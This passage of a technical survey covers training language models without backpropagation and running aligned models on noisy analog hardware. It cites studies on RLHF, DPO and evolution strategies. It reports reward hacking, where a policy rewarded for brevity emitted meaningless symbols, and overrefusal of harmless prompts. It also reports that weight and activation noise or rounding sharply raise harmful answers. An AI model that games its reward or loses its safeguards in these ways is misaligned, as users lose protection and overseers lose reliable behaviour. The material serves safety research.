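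Measurement noise adds a second error. If each reading of the loss has an independent error of standard deviation s, the difference between two readings has variance 2s². Dividing by (2ε)² gives s²/(2ε²), and multiplying by the average of |z|², which is d, adds d·s²/(2ε²) to the estimate's mean squared size. This exceeds the first term once s is larger than about 1.4 × ε × |g|. In the small network |g| is about 8.9, so with s = 0.01 the noise dominates when ε falls below roughly 0.0008. A larger ε reduces the noise error, until the curvature of the loss distorts the estimate. As training approaches a good solution, g shrinks and the noise stays the same, so the device stops improving before it reaches that solution. On memory cells that are hard to write precisely, the weights may also not move along the intended z.

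*Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning* compares FFzero, which randomly perturbs one layer at a time, with random perturbation of the whole network. The tests used MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and networks with up to ten hidden layers. As depth increased, accuracy with whole-network perturbation fell to about the level of guessing, while FFzero's hardly changed, because d counts only the weights of the layer being trained. FFzero was also more accurate than whole-network perturbation on a simulated photonic network with two 784 × 784 meshes, which have about 1.2 million settings in total. It was less accurate than backpropagation in all of these tests, which were run only in software.

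Guo, Aadhi and colleagues (2025), in *Fully analog end-to-end online training*, trained two weights on a physical chip. Each weight is a tiny ring that controls how much light of one colour passes. Here a perturbation is a small extra voltage, which avoids the writing problem. The chip separated two classes of points with over 90% accuracy when the boundary was a straight line, and over 80% when the task required a quadratic function, which a digital controller supplied. In simulation only, a network of 210 weights reached over 97% on another small task.

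The chip could also keep learning while in use. When Guo and colleagues rotated the boundary between the classes without signalling the change to the chip, it usually recovered within about 20 seconds. Continued learning would help the chip cope with drift and temperature changes, but it would also make the chip differ from the version an inspector last examined.

Zeroth-order training provides neither a usable gradient nor a local error signal, but it does allow the slope along any chosen direction to be measured with two runs. This is enough to test a specific suspicion about a few weights, but not to search through billions.

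### How far the methods scale

The following ImageNet results all come from digital computers, so they allow a rough comparison of the training rules apart from the hardware. Most appear in Al Mubasher and Awad's August 2026 survey, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*.

| Training rule | Measure | Error | Error with backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment with learned feedback weights (Weight Mirror) | Top guess, ResNet-50 | 23.4% | 22.9% |
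| Product feedback alignment | Top guess, ResNet-18 | 30.7% | 30.3% |
| Forward-forward | Top guess | 73.8% | 23.8% (ResNet-50) |
| Equilibrium propagation (Kerjan and colleagues) | Top five guesses, ten-layer network | 13.23% | 12.2% |

Feedback alignment with fixed random feedback weights reached only about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy. Training the feedback weights to match the forward weights nearly closes the gap, but a device then has to maintain two matching sets of weights, which is part of what random feedback was meant to avoid.

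Al Mubasher and Awad conclude that no family of alternatives matches backpropagation's combination of scale, generality and fit with existing hardware. Their survey lists no full ImageNet result for equilibrium propagation, although Kerjan and colleagues had published one in June. That result narrows the gap but does not overturn the conclusion. The survey's test is whether a strictly local rule can match backpropagation on ImageNet or on a GPT-class language model with comparable computing power. In the network of Kerjan and colleagues, errors still travel back through the forward weights while the system settles, so the rule is not local in that sense.

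The gap is far wider on physical devices. Apart from Wang and colleagues' digital model with optical feedback, the device experiments had between two and about 10,000 trainable parameters, and none involved training a language model. Any capable language model that runs on analog hardware in the near future will almost certainly have started as a digital model trained by backpropagation.

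## Training a model on human preferences

People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to define a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on these choices. The usual method relies on backpropagation in two steps, only one of which involves the hardware that will run the finished model.

### How RLHF works

RLHF usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good answers. It then has three steps:

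1. People compare two answers to the same prompt x and mark the one they prefer. Call the preferred answer y_w and the other y_l.
2. Developers train a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score r(x, y). They treat σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), as the probability that a person prefers y_w, and adjust the reward model until it gives a high probability to the choices people made. A lead of 2 points, for example, corresponds to 88%.
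3. The language model, now called the policy, writes answers to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and developers change the policy's weights θ to raise the scores.

The third step includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *EvoPref*, write the quantity to maximise as

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to an answer, π_ref is the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the policy's own answers. Without the penalty, a policy can find answers that score well and are useless. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for brevity. Reinforcement learning with little or no penalty sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols.

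To improve the policy, developers follow the policy gradient:

gradient of the average reward = average of A(x, y) × ∇θ log π_θ(y|x).

The advantage A is just a number, equal to the answer's reward, after the penalty, minus the average reward. The second factor is the gradient, which describes how each weight affects the probability of the answer.

For example, a policy with one adjustable number, θ, might give a good answer with probability σ(θ) = 0.3 and a bad one otherwise. If the rewards are 1 and 0, the average reward is 0.3 and the advantages are 0.7 and −0.3. The derivatives of the two log-probabilities are also 0.7 and −0.3. The average of advantage times derivative, weighted by probability, is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × (−0.3) × (−0.3) = 0.21. This is the true slope of the average reward, computed without differentiating the reward.

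Many recent experiments use a version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes a group of K answers to each prompt, and the advantage of each answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update then maximises the average of

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) × A],

where ρ is the answer's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. Clipping ρ to a narrow range limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. The gradient enters through ρ.

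### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives it from the penalised objective above, for which the best possible policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The comparison of two answers to one prompt uses only the difference between their rewards, so the Z term cancels. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on the comparisons, by reducing

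L = −log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving the probability of the other lowers the loss to 0.626. The gradient of the loss is −β(1 − p)[∇θ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇θ log π_θ(y_l|x)], where p is the value of the σ term. Pairs that the policy already ranks confidently have a p near 1, so they hardly change the policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reports results similar to or better than those of existing RLHF methods, with almost no tuning.

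| Step | Derivative it needs |
|---|---|
| Train the reward model | Loss with respect to the reward model's weights |
| Score an answer | None |
| Compute the penalty | None, only the answer's probability under both models |
| Update by policy gradient or GRPO | Log-probability of each sampled answer with respect to the policy's weights |
| Update by DPO | Log-probabilities of both answers with respect to the policy's weights |

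### The reward model can stay digital

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that, for the same objective, only the policy π_θ depends on the weights being trained during the policy update. The reward model and the original model are fixed. The policy could therefore run on a photonic chip and send its text to a GPU, where a reward model trained by ordinary backpropagation would score it. The reward model would add no noise to the score, although noise in the policy can change the text.

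The original model is harder to keep. RLHF uses the original model's probabilities for answers the policy has just written, so that model must remain available throughout training. A device trained in place overwrites its original state as it learns, and a second device would match that state only approximately. DPO avoids this problem because its answers are fixed in advance, and a developer can measure the original model's probabilities for them once and store the results. If all the training is confined to an adapter, switching the adapter off restores the original model.

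Only the derivative of log π_θ then depends on the policy's hardware. Researchers have tried replacing this derivative, computing it in a simulation, and leaving the weights unchanged.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies find an update by testing many slightly altered models. Qiu and colleagues repeat four steps:

1. Draw 30 random directions, z₁ to z₃₀, each with one standard Gaussian number for every weight in the model.
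2. For each direction, add 0.001 × z to the weights, let the altered model answer the training questions, record its reward R, and subtract the change again.
3. Turn the 30 rewards into scores A by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation.
4. Add α/30 × (A₁z₁ + … + A₃₀z₃₀) to the weights, with α = 0.0005.

They tested the method mainly on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. After 500 rounds, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy had risen from 8.1% to 61.2%. The best of five reinforcement-learning set-ups reached 51.3% with the same number of scored answers. Evolution strategies also scored highest on the six other models. The researchers used the same evolution-strategies settings for all of them, but tuned some of the reinforcement-learning runs separately for each model.

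Thirty directions is surprisingly few for eight billion weights, given that earlier work used 10,000 or more for networks with a few million. Qiu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a large model may involve few effective dimensions, which would allow larger steps. Ba, Zheng and colleagues found in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) that larger models need fewer directions.

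The number of directions needed also depends on how the rewards enter the update. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han got improvements from only two directions once they stopped normalising right-or-wrong rewards. With two directions, normalisation turns any unequal pair of rewards into +1 and −1, so a lead of one lucky answer moves the weights as far as a large lead. This would matter more on a noisy chip, where small leads are often due to noise. Ba and colleagues, however, found normalisation essential with larger populations, where one small difference has less influence.

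### Evolving preferences

The Countdown experiment tests reasoning rather than alignment, because a program can check the answers. *ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) applies an evolutionary method to preferences. It first trains a low-rank adapter by supervised fine-tuning, which uses backpropagation. It then splits each adapter matrix into fixed patterns and a strength for each pattern (a singular value decomposition) and evolves only the strengths. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this leaves about 1,800 numbers to search.

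They trained Mistral-7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, using a learned reward model. The evolved version earned a higher reward than a GRPO version with the same kind of adapter. But GPT-4o, which was not used in training, rated each version better on 12% of the test prompts and rated the other 76% as ties. Evolution therefore matched GRPO in this independent comparison, despite earning a higher reward.

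The method's computing requirements depend on the task. To train a model to follow checkable instructions, Korotyshova and colleagues generated 1.76 million answers, about 14 times as many as GRPO used. The evolved model satisfied 55.5% of the test prompts, compared with 48.3% when GRPO trained an adapter and 69.2% when it trained the full model. In another test, rounding the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model to 4 bits lowered its accuracy on mathematics by only 1.1 percentage points. This is encouraging for coarse hardware, although read noise, unlike rounding error, changes from run to run.

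Guo, Wu and Yiu evolved whole adapters. Their method, EvoPref, keeps a population of 32 adapters for Mistral-7B and scores each on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. It favours adapters that no other adapter beats on all three, and produces new ones by adding random changes and averaging pairs. A separate archive keeps the best adapter for each combination of scores. Over 30 runs with equal computing time, the median results were:

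| Measure | EvoPref | DPO | ORPO, a relative of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RewardBench, a preference test | 75.5% | 74.9% | 75.0% |
| Safe answers to adversarial prompts | 91.2% | 89.2% | 89.7% |
| Groups of prompts handled with over 60% accuracy | 82.5% | 67.1% | 70.0% |

The improvement in breadth is large and the other two are small. The safety result also calls for some caution because the study used the same classifier, Llama Guard 3, to select adapters during training and to grade the final answers. Evolution could have favored adapters that satisfy that classifier in particular. The study included no human evaluation.

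Both experiments suggest that, on digital hardware, a search without gradients can match gradient-based preference training when the search starts from a capable model and changes only an adapter. Neither method replaces the earlier training, which used backpropagation.

### Forgetting

Later training can undo safety training, so it matters what else changes when a model is trained by evolution. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (January 2026), Abdi, Gupta and colleagues repeated the method of Qiu and colleagues on two smaller models. GRPO did slightly better than evolution on most tasks and far better on Countdown, where Llama-3.2-1B reached 37.6% with GRPO and 15.2% with evolution.

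They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. With evolution, the Countdown score had nearly stopped improving after 200 rounds, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its peak. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. Evolution moved the weights about 1,000 times as far from their starting point as GRPO did.

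*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, April 2026) compares evolution and GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model that learned four tasks in turn. Accuracy on the tasks was similar under both methods. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, evolution lowered the score from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it to 78.3%. Evolution did better on following instructions, where it gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

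Their explanation is that most of the movement is a random walk. Most directions in weight space have no effect on the task, so the rewards carry no information about them, and each round adds a random step there. For d weights and T rounds with N directions each, the expected squared distance is

|Δθ|² ≈ α²dT/N.

Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075, N = 30 and about 4 billion weights. With these settings, the formula gives a distance of 87 after the first 100 rounds and 173 after 400. They measured 87.28 and 173.00. GRPO moved the weights by 1.00 and 1.84.

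The weights can move far without much forgetting, because most of those directions may not affect other abilities either. In August, Ba and colleagues found that a small set of the larger weight changes accounted for nearly all the improvement on the task. With suitable training, the model largely kept its other abilities. Ba and colleagues attribute the earlier forgetting to overfitting on small training sets, which is plausible because both earlier studies used 200 training examples per task. If this explanation is right, the risk of forgetting is greatest when data is scarce, as carefully collected human preferences often are.

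Qiu and colleagues expect evolution to preserve ethical guardrails better than reinforcement learning does, because evolution exploits flaws in the reward less often. In their brevity experiment, evolution never produced the meaningless symbols, even without a penalty. But the evidence on forgetting comes from HellaSwag and MMLU, which do not measure refusals, so it neither confirms nor refutes their expectation. A developer who uses evolution to train an already aligned model would have to test its refusals again.

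### The digital assumptions behind evolution

Evolution strategies need no backward pass, which makes them look ideal for analog chips. Yet the implementation by Qiu and colleagues relies on digital hardware in three ways:

- It stores only the random seed for each direction and regenerates all eight billion numbers from it when needed.
- It subtracts the same numbers after each test, which restores the original weights to within rounding error.
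- The altered models always choose the most probable next token, so that any difference in reward comes from the weights and not from chance.

Analog memory undermines all three because each write adds an error, so a chip does not store the exact change that the seed specifies. If the largest weight on an array is 0.1, the 6.7% noise setting that Li and colleagues use for phase-change memory corresponds to an error of 0.0067 per weight, almost seven times the intended change of 0.001.

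If the weights were rewritten before every test, these errors would cause most of the variation in reward. For small changes, the useful part of the update would shrink by a factor of √(1 + 6.7²), or about 6.8. Recovering the original accuracy would take about 46 times as many directions (the square of 6.8), or roughly 1,400 instead of 30. Larger intended changes would be easier to distinguish from the errors, but they could not be made much larger, because noise of 6.7% already ruins an unadapted language model.

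Subtracting a change to restore the weights is another write, which adds its own error. The 500 rounds on Countdown changed the weights 15,000 times and restored them as many times. These errors accumulate if the chip applies each write as an increment. The chip could instead rewrite every cell from stored target values, but that requires a digital master copy, which could itself be trained instead. Read noise can also change which token is most probable, so the same altered model may receive different rewards on different runs.

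An engineer could in principle measure the weights after each write and use the measured changes in the update. The write errors would then be part of the random change being tested, and evolution only requires knowing what that change was. But the engineer would have to read and store billions of values for every direction, which removes the advantage of using seeds.

Evolving a digital adapter on an analog base is more practical. The seeds and subtractions remain exact, and every altered model shares the same programming errors in the base, so only read noise disturbs comparisons between the models. Korotyshova et al. and Guo, Wu and Yiu have shown that adapters are large enough for preference training, but only on GPUs.

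### Training a digital adapter on an analog base

Li and colleagues use the same division but train the adapter with gradients. A GPU computes the gradients through a simulation of the noisy base, with fresh random errors for each batch, so the adapter learns to compensate for the noise while it learns the task.

The reinforcement learning experiment used GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 16 answers per question and 500 updates. Four simple reward functions scored the reasoning format and the final answer. Accuracy rose from 37.98% to 70.74% on the simulated analog version of Llama 3.1 8B and from 67.63% to 85.06% on the digital version. Training therefore cut the gap between them by half, to about 14 points. The experiment did not involve human preferences, but GRPO uses only the value of the reward, so a learned reward model could replace the four functions.

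The simulated noise in this experiment was 3.0%, less than half the 6.7% that Li and colleagues used elsewhere, though they say the hardware would be no less noisy. At 6.7%, all 16 of the untrained analog model's answers to a question were often almost random. The answers then earned about the same low reward, so their advantages were close to zero and GRPO had almost no training signal.

A simple calculation shows how abruptly this happens. If the reward depends only on correctness and every question is equally hard, a model that is right 1% of the time gets all 16 answers wrong on 85% of questions and learns nothing from them. A model that is right 38% of the time, like the analog model at 3.0% noise, gets all 16 wrong on about one question in 2,000.

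Supervised training does not have this problem, because the example text supplies a target for every token however badly the model writes. Li and colleagues did use 6.7% noise when they trained the model to follow instructions. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, where guessing scores 25%, rose from 29.48% to 67.71%. The digital model scored 78.91%. They propose supervised training at the full noise level before reinforcement learning. By the same reasoning, DPO should suit a noisy model better than GRPO at the start, because people have already supplied both a better and a worse answer.

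Accuracy also depends strongly on the noise during use. The adapter trained at 3.0% noise scored 83.55% on GSM8K when the noise during use was 2.0%, almost as well as the digital model. In a more detailed simulation of newly programmed phase-change memory, it scored 77.71%. These language-model experiments left out the converters, which would add further errors.

Li and colleagues tested drift on MobileBERT, a far smaller model. They corrected for the average fall in conductance but did not retrain the adapters:

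| Time since programming | Answering questions about a text (SQuAD) | Average of eight language tasks (GLUE) | Judging grammar (CoLA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital model | 89.2 | 78.8 | 50.5 |
| None | 89.1 | 78.8 | 46.0 |
| One day | 88.4 | 78.3 | 42.7 |
| One month | 87.5 | 77.8 | 39.8 |
| One year | 86.5 | 77.4 | 39.1 |
| Ten years | 85.4 | 76.9 | 37.3 |

The average score fell by 2 points over ten simulated years, while the grammar score fell by almost 9. Preference training might be as stable as the average or as fragile as the grammar task, and finding out would require a separate test. Larger models were more robust, with BERT-Large losing about half a point on SQuAD over ten simulated years.

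A developer can repair some of the damage with a new adapter, without rewriting the analog cells. When Li and colleagues reduced the converters from 8 bits to 6, the SQuAD score after ten years was 60.8, and an updated adapter raised it to 74.2. But if the adapter also holds the results of preference training, each repair changes those results, and the developer has to check the model's behaviour again.

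### Noisy gradients and small updates

In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (October 2026), Li, Wu and Chen put the adapter itself on simulated analog arrays, so noise affects the forward pass, the backward pass and the writing of each update. Their main tests used 7-bit input converters, 2% input noise and cells with 100 distinct levels.

The converters can represent most inputs only in coarse steps, because the largest input sets their range and a few inputs in a language model are always much larger than the rest. Li, Wu and Chen therefore divide the large inputs to the base by fixed factors and multiply the matching weights by the same factors, which leaves the exact result unchanged. In the adapter, they send the eight largest inputs through a separate path, which they assume has no input errors.

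Writing weights to the cells needs a different remedy. If an adapter's weights range from −0.1 to 0.1 in 100 steps, the smallest possible change is 0.002, so a training update of 0.0003 would round to zero every time. A digital accumulator adds up these updates until they are large enough to write. After seven of them it holds 0.0021, sends one pulse that changes the cell's weight by 0.002, and keeps the remaining 0.0001.

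On question answering with Llama-3-8B and a standard optimiser, the F1 score, which measures overlap with the right answer, changed as follows:

| Simulated hardware | Input correction | Accumulator | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No input errors | No | Yes | 48.5 |
| Noisy | No | Yes | 31.5 |
| Noisy | Yes | No | 30.3 |
| Noisy | Yes | Yes | 43.9 |

A noisy backward pass can therefore train an adapter fairly well, but both corrections are necessary. Only the attention weights in the model's first six layers were analog, so a fully analog model would probably lose more. The training was also supervised, and GRPO would still have the problem of a weak signal in a noisy model.

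Preference training on analog cells would depend heavily on the accumulator, because the weight updates are small. The GRPO run by Hoy and colleagues changed a typical weight by 0.000016 over its whole first task, less than a hundredth of the 0.002 step. One round of evolution with the settings of Qiu and colleagues changes a typical weight by 0.00009. The accumulator has to hold a precise digital number for every trainable weight. This is practical for an adapter, but training the whole model would take up much of the memory that analog storage saves.

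### Leaving the weights alone

A developer can also apply preferences after the model produces its answers. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The device only has to answer the prompt n times. A digital computer can do the scoring. Because it scores the text that the noisy device actually produced, programming noise and drift need no correction at this stage.

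If each answer independently has probability p of being acceptable, the probability that at least one of n answers is acceptable is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.3 and n = 8, this is 94%. For p = 0.01 and n = 16, it is only 15%. Selection can therefore make a model's better behaviour more common, but it cannot supply behaviour that the model almost never shows.

Selection also keeps the system close to the original model without an explicit penalty. When no two answers tie, the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones is log n − (n − 1)/n. It grows slowly, from 0.64 for n = 4 to 1.84 for n = 16. A larger n is still risky because the candidates are more likely to include an answer that the reward model scores too highly.

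How much selection can help depends on how the model was trained. Ba and colleagues measured how often at least one of 16 or 32 answers to a reasoning problem was correct. Training on GSM8K with GRPO usually made single answers more accurate, but in 15 of 18 comparisons it left this measure lower than in the untrained model. Training with evolution raised the measure on average. These figures are an upper limit for selection, because reaching them would take a judge that always picks a correct answer when there is one. Nobody can check preferences as reliably as arithmetic.

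Generating n candidate answers takes n times the computation of generating one. This may be acceptable on hardware that uses little energy. If an analog chip used a fortieth of a GPU's energy per answer, generating sixteen answers on it would still use less energy than generating one on the GPU, not counting the energy used for scoring.

Putting instructions in the prompt takes even less effort. A developer writes the rules in plain language, and the model reads them before each request. The instructions are digital text, so they do not drift, and anyone can inspect or change them. But they work only if the model can follow them, and noise can destroy that ability. At 6.7% noise, the unadapted Llama 3.1 8B was hardly better than guessing on HellaSwag. A noisy model would probably need an adapter first.

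Neither method changes the model itself, so someone who controls the chip can run the model without the instructions or the selection. Both methods are therefore better suited to a service that the developer runs than to a device that the developer sells.

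## Moving an aligned model onto noisy hardware

When a developer programs an aligned model into an analog chip, noise can alter the model's behaviour. Preparing the model to withstand noise, which often means retraining it, can also alter its behaviour.

### Retraining a model to withstand noise

Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, prepared two small chat models, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B. They lacked the original training data, so they had each model write 20 billion tokens of its own, less than 1% of what it was first trained on. They then trained a copy to give every next token the same probability as the original does, a technique called distillation. Three changes made the copy robust:

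- In the forward pass, they added fresh random noise to the weights, at 2–3% of the largest weight in each channel. The backward pass used the clean weights.
- They rounded each analog layer's inputs and outputs to 8 bits over fixed ranges, as a chip's converters would.
- After every update, they clipped the largest weights.

Clipping helped more than the noise did. A chip assigns its highest conductance to the largest weight, so a few very large weights confine the others to the bottom of the range. Suppose the largest weight is 1, a typical weight is 0.05, and the noise is 2% of the range. The typical weight then has an error of 40%. Clipping the weights at 0.25 spreads them over four times as much of the range, which reduces the typical weight's error to 10%.

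To test the result, Büchel and colleagues simulated programming noise based on measurements from a 64-core phase-change chip. They drew the noise ten times, with each draw representing one programmed chip. The ± figures show the spread between draws.

| Accuracy | Original, digital | Original, chip noise | Prepared, chip noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, average of nine benchmarks | 70.0% | 62.0% | 66.2% |
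| Phi-3-mini, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.9% | 58.5 ± 8.1% | 71.4 ± 1.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, average of nine benchmarks | 45.5% | 35.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 45.8% | 22.6 ± 1.7% | 30.8 ± 1.4% |

Preparation recovered about half of the average loss, even though the simulation included 8-bit converters for the prepared models and not for the originals. It also made the simulated chips far more alike, at least for Phi-3-mini. But preparing that model took about 230 hours on 96 older GPUs, so others train only a low-rank adapter. Larger models have been studied less. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that earlier analog studies of language models covered only 1 to 3 billion parameters.

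### What happened to refusals

Büchel and colleagues also measured whether their models still followed instructions and refused harmful requests. They used XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as asking how to "kill" a Python process. A well-aligned model refuses the harmful requests and answers the others.

| Model | Followed all instructions in a prompt | Refused harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
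|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, digital | 51.9% | 82.0% | 18.4% |
| Phi-3-mini, chip noise | 44.8 ± 3.4% | 73.3 ± 6.7% | 11.4 ± 4.4% |
| Prepared Phi-3-mini, digital | 48.6% | 81.5% | 16.0% |
| Prepared Phi-3-mini, chip noise | 49.8 ± 0.4% | 80.7 ± 2.5% | 16.5 ± 3.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, digital | 49.5% | 77.0% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, chip noise | 37.7 ± 3.7% | 79.1 ± 8.7% | 11.4 ± 4.1% |
| Prepared Llama-3.2-1B, digital | 43.8% | 88.5% | 16.4% |
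| Prepared Llama-3.2-1B, chip noise | 41.6 ± 2.4% | 87.5 ± 2.4% | 16.7 ± 4.3% |

Noise made the unprepared Phi-3-mini answer more of both the harmful and the harmless requests. The gap between the two refusal rates shrank only from 63.6 to 61.9 percentage points, so the model still distinguished the two kinds of request almost as well as before.

Phi-3-mini's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 8.7 points, and the unprepared Llama's rose by 2. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the 95% margins are about 5 points for Phi-3-mini and about 6 for Llama, so the data do not show whether noise affected Llama's refusals.

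Retraining Llama for noisy hardware changed its refusals more than the noise did. Before any noise was added, the retrained model refused twice as many harmless requests as the original. Retraining could also make a model refuse too little. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) compared 32 models and concluded that further training and distillation may systematically weaken safety. A developer should therefore test the retrained model on a GPU before programming it into a chip.

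### Preparing a model without retraining

The method of Karfakis and Gupta, which recovered most of Phi-4's accuracy in simulation, avoids this problem because it changes only how the chip represents each layer. With the rotation of the outputs left out, their rewriting of a layer is

Wx = (WRᵀ)(R(x − μ)) + Wμ,

where x is the input, μ is its average over some sample data, and R is a rotation. The two sides are equal because RᵀR = 1. The chip multiplies by WRᵀ, and digital circuits add the constant Wμ, which the developer has computed in advance. In two of the three models that Karfakis and Gupta examined, the average made up between a quarter and a third of the inputs' total squared size. Subtracting it keeps that part of the calculation away from the noise.

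The rotation spreads large weights out. For example, a rotation whose entries are all ½ or −½ turns the row of weights (0.8, 0, 0, 0) into four weights of size 0.4, halving the largest weight. Device noise scales with the largest weight, so it halves too. The rotation doesn't change the length of the input, so the output error also halves. In real models, rotating both inputs and outputs cut the ratio of the largest weight to a typical one by a factor of 2.5 to 2.9.

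This approach is attractive for alignment because the digital master copy still computes the function the developer aligned and tested, so any change in refusals must come from the hardware. But Karfakis and Gupta judge success by accuracy, and Phi-4's refusals might not recover as well as its benchmark scores.

### Why errors compound in generated text

Noise lowered Phi-3-mini's score by 21 points on GSM8K, where the model has to write out its reasoning, but by only 8 points on average. Most language models are autoregressive, so they write one token at a time and build on earlier tokens without revising them. If noise turns "water" into "wine", every later word has to fit a sentence about wine. Suppose noise changes one token in a thousand and any change spoils the answer. The probability that a 500-token answer is unspoiled is then 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. This overstates the damage because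 many changes are harmless, but it shows why noise harms long answers most.

Refusals may be similarly vulnerable. A model's first few words often determine whether it refuses, so a single changed token there could turn a refusal into an answer.

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks, fill in the tokens they are most confident about, and return to the others once more of the context is known. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that these models lose less accuracy to weight noise than autoregressive models do. Drawing new noise in each round worked no better than keeping the same noise throughout, which argues against the explanation that noise averages out over the many rounds. The timing of decisions did matter. When Feng and colleagues forced a small model to finalize a token in the first round, the later text departed from the reference 84% of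 the time, compared with 27% when the model waited eight rounds.

Feng and colleagues also tested models on physical hardware, a cluster of 16 chips that store weights in flash memory. The chips did the multiplications by stored weights, and digital processors did the rest. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 51.2% for the autoregressive Llama-3-8B and from 70.2% to 62.8% for LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model. These two models also differ in their training, but pairs of much smaller models matched in size showed the same pattern. They estimate that diffusion models can tolerate 1.4 to 3 times as much noise as autoregressive ones. More rounds of filling in reduce the loss of accuracy further but take more time and energy.

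Running attention on analog arrays gives errors another way to compound, because the model repeatedly reads its stored record of earlier tokens. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) reports that noise does the most harm to the records of the first and most recent tokens. A scheme that protects these records cut average perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 33.91 to 11.95.

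### Is safety lost before ability?

Safety training makes small changes to a model that has already learned its abilities, so noise might erase those changes before it damages the abilities. Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz tested this in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025) by adding Gaussian noise to activations. Harmful outputs rose by up to 27%, while step-by-step reasoning stayed largely intact. It is unclear from the abstract whether 27% is a relative rise or a rise in percentage points. If the starting rate were 10%, a relative rise would bring it to 12.7% and a percentage-point rise to 37%, so the result is better evidence that noise increases harmful outputs than of how much it increases them.

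Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, studied software shortcuts that compute activations inexactly to save time. Some of these round activations, much as an analog chip's converters do. All seven shortcuts weakened safety. Zhang and colleagues then added simulated noise to ten models and looked for the level that did most harm, using 520 harmful requests:

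| Model | Harmful answers, no noise | Harmful answers, worst noise | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.3% | 56.7% | 7.84, 7.91 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0% | 37.5% | 5.74, 5.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 69.2% | 8.05, 14.79 |

For the first two models, safety collapsed while perplexity hardly changed. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity nearly doubled, so Zhang and colleagues understate the effect on usefulness when they describe it as almost nil for this model too. Perplexity on encyclopedia text is also a weak test of ability, because a model can predict ordinary sentences well and still get its arithmetic wrong.

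The rate of harmful answers rose with noise up to a certain level, then fell as the models began to produce gibberish. A low rate can therefore be a sign that the model is broken.

A 2026 study gives a more mixed picture because it measured ability with 11 benchmarks. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, disturbed Llama-3-8B in several ways and had two classifiers judge its answers:

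| Disturbance | Average ability | Harmful answers, HarmBench classifier | Harmful answers, Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% |
| Mild weight noise | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Strong weight noise | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% |
| Strongest activation noise | 51.8% | 23.3% | 62.7% |

Safety and ability fell together here. For about the same loss of ability, rounding reduced safety more than mild weight noise did, and analog hardware introduces both rounding and noise. The classifiers disagreed widely about the most disturbed model, perhaps because its garbled answers were hard to judge.

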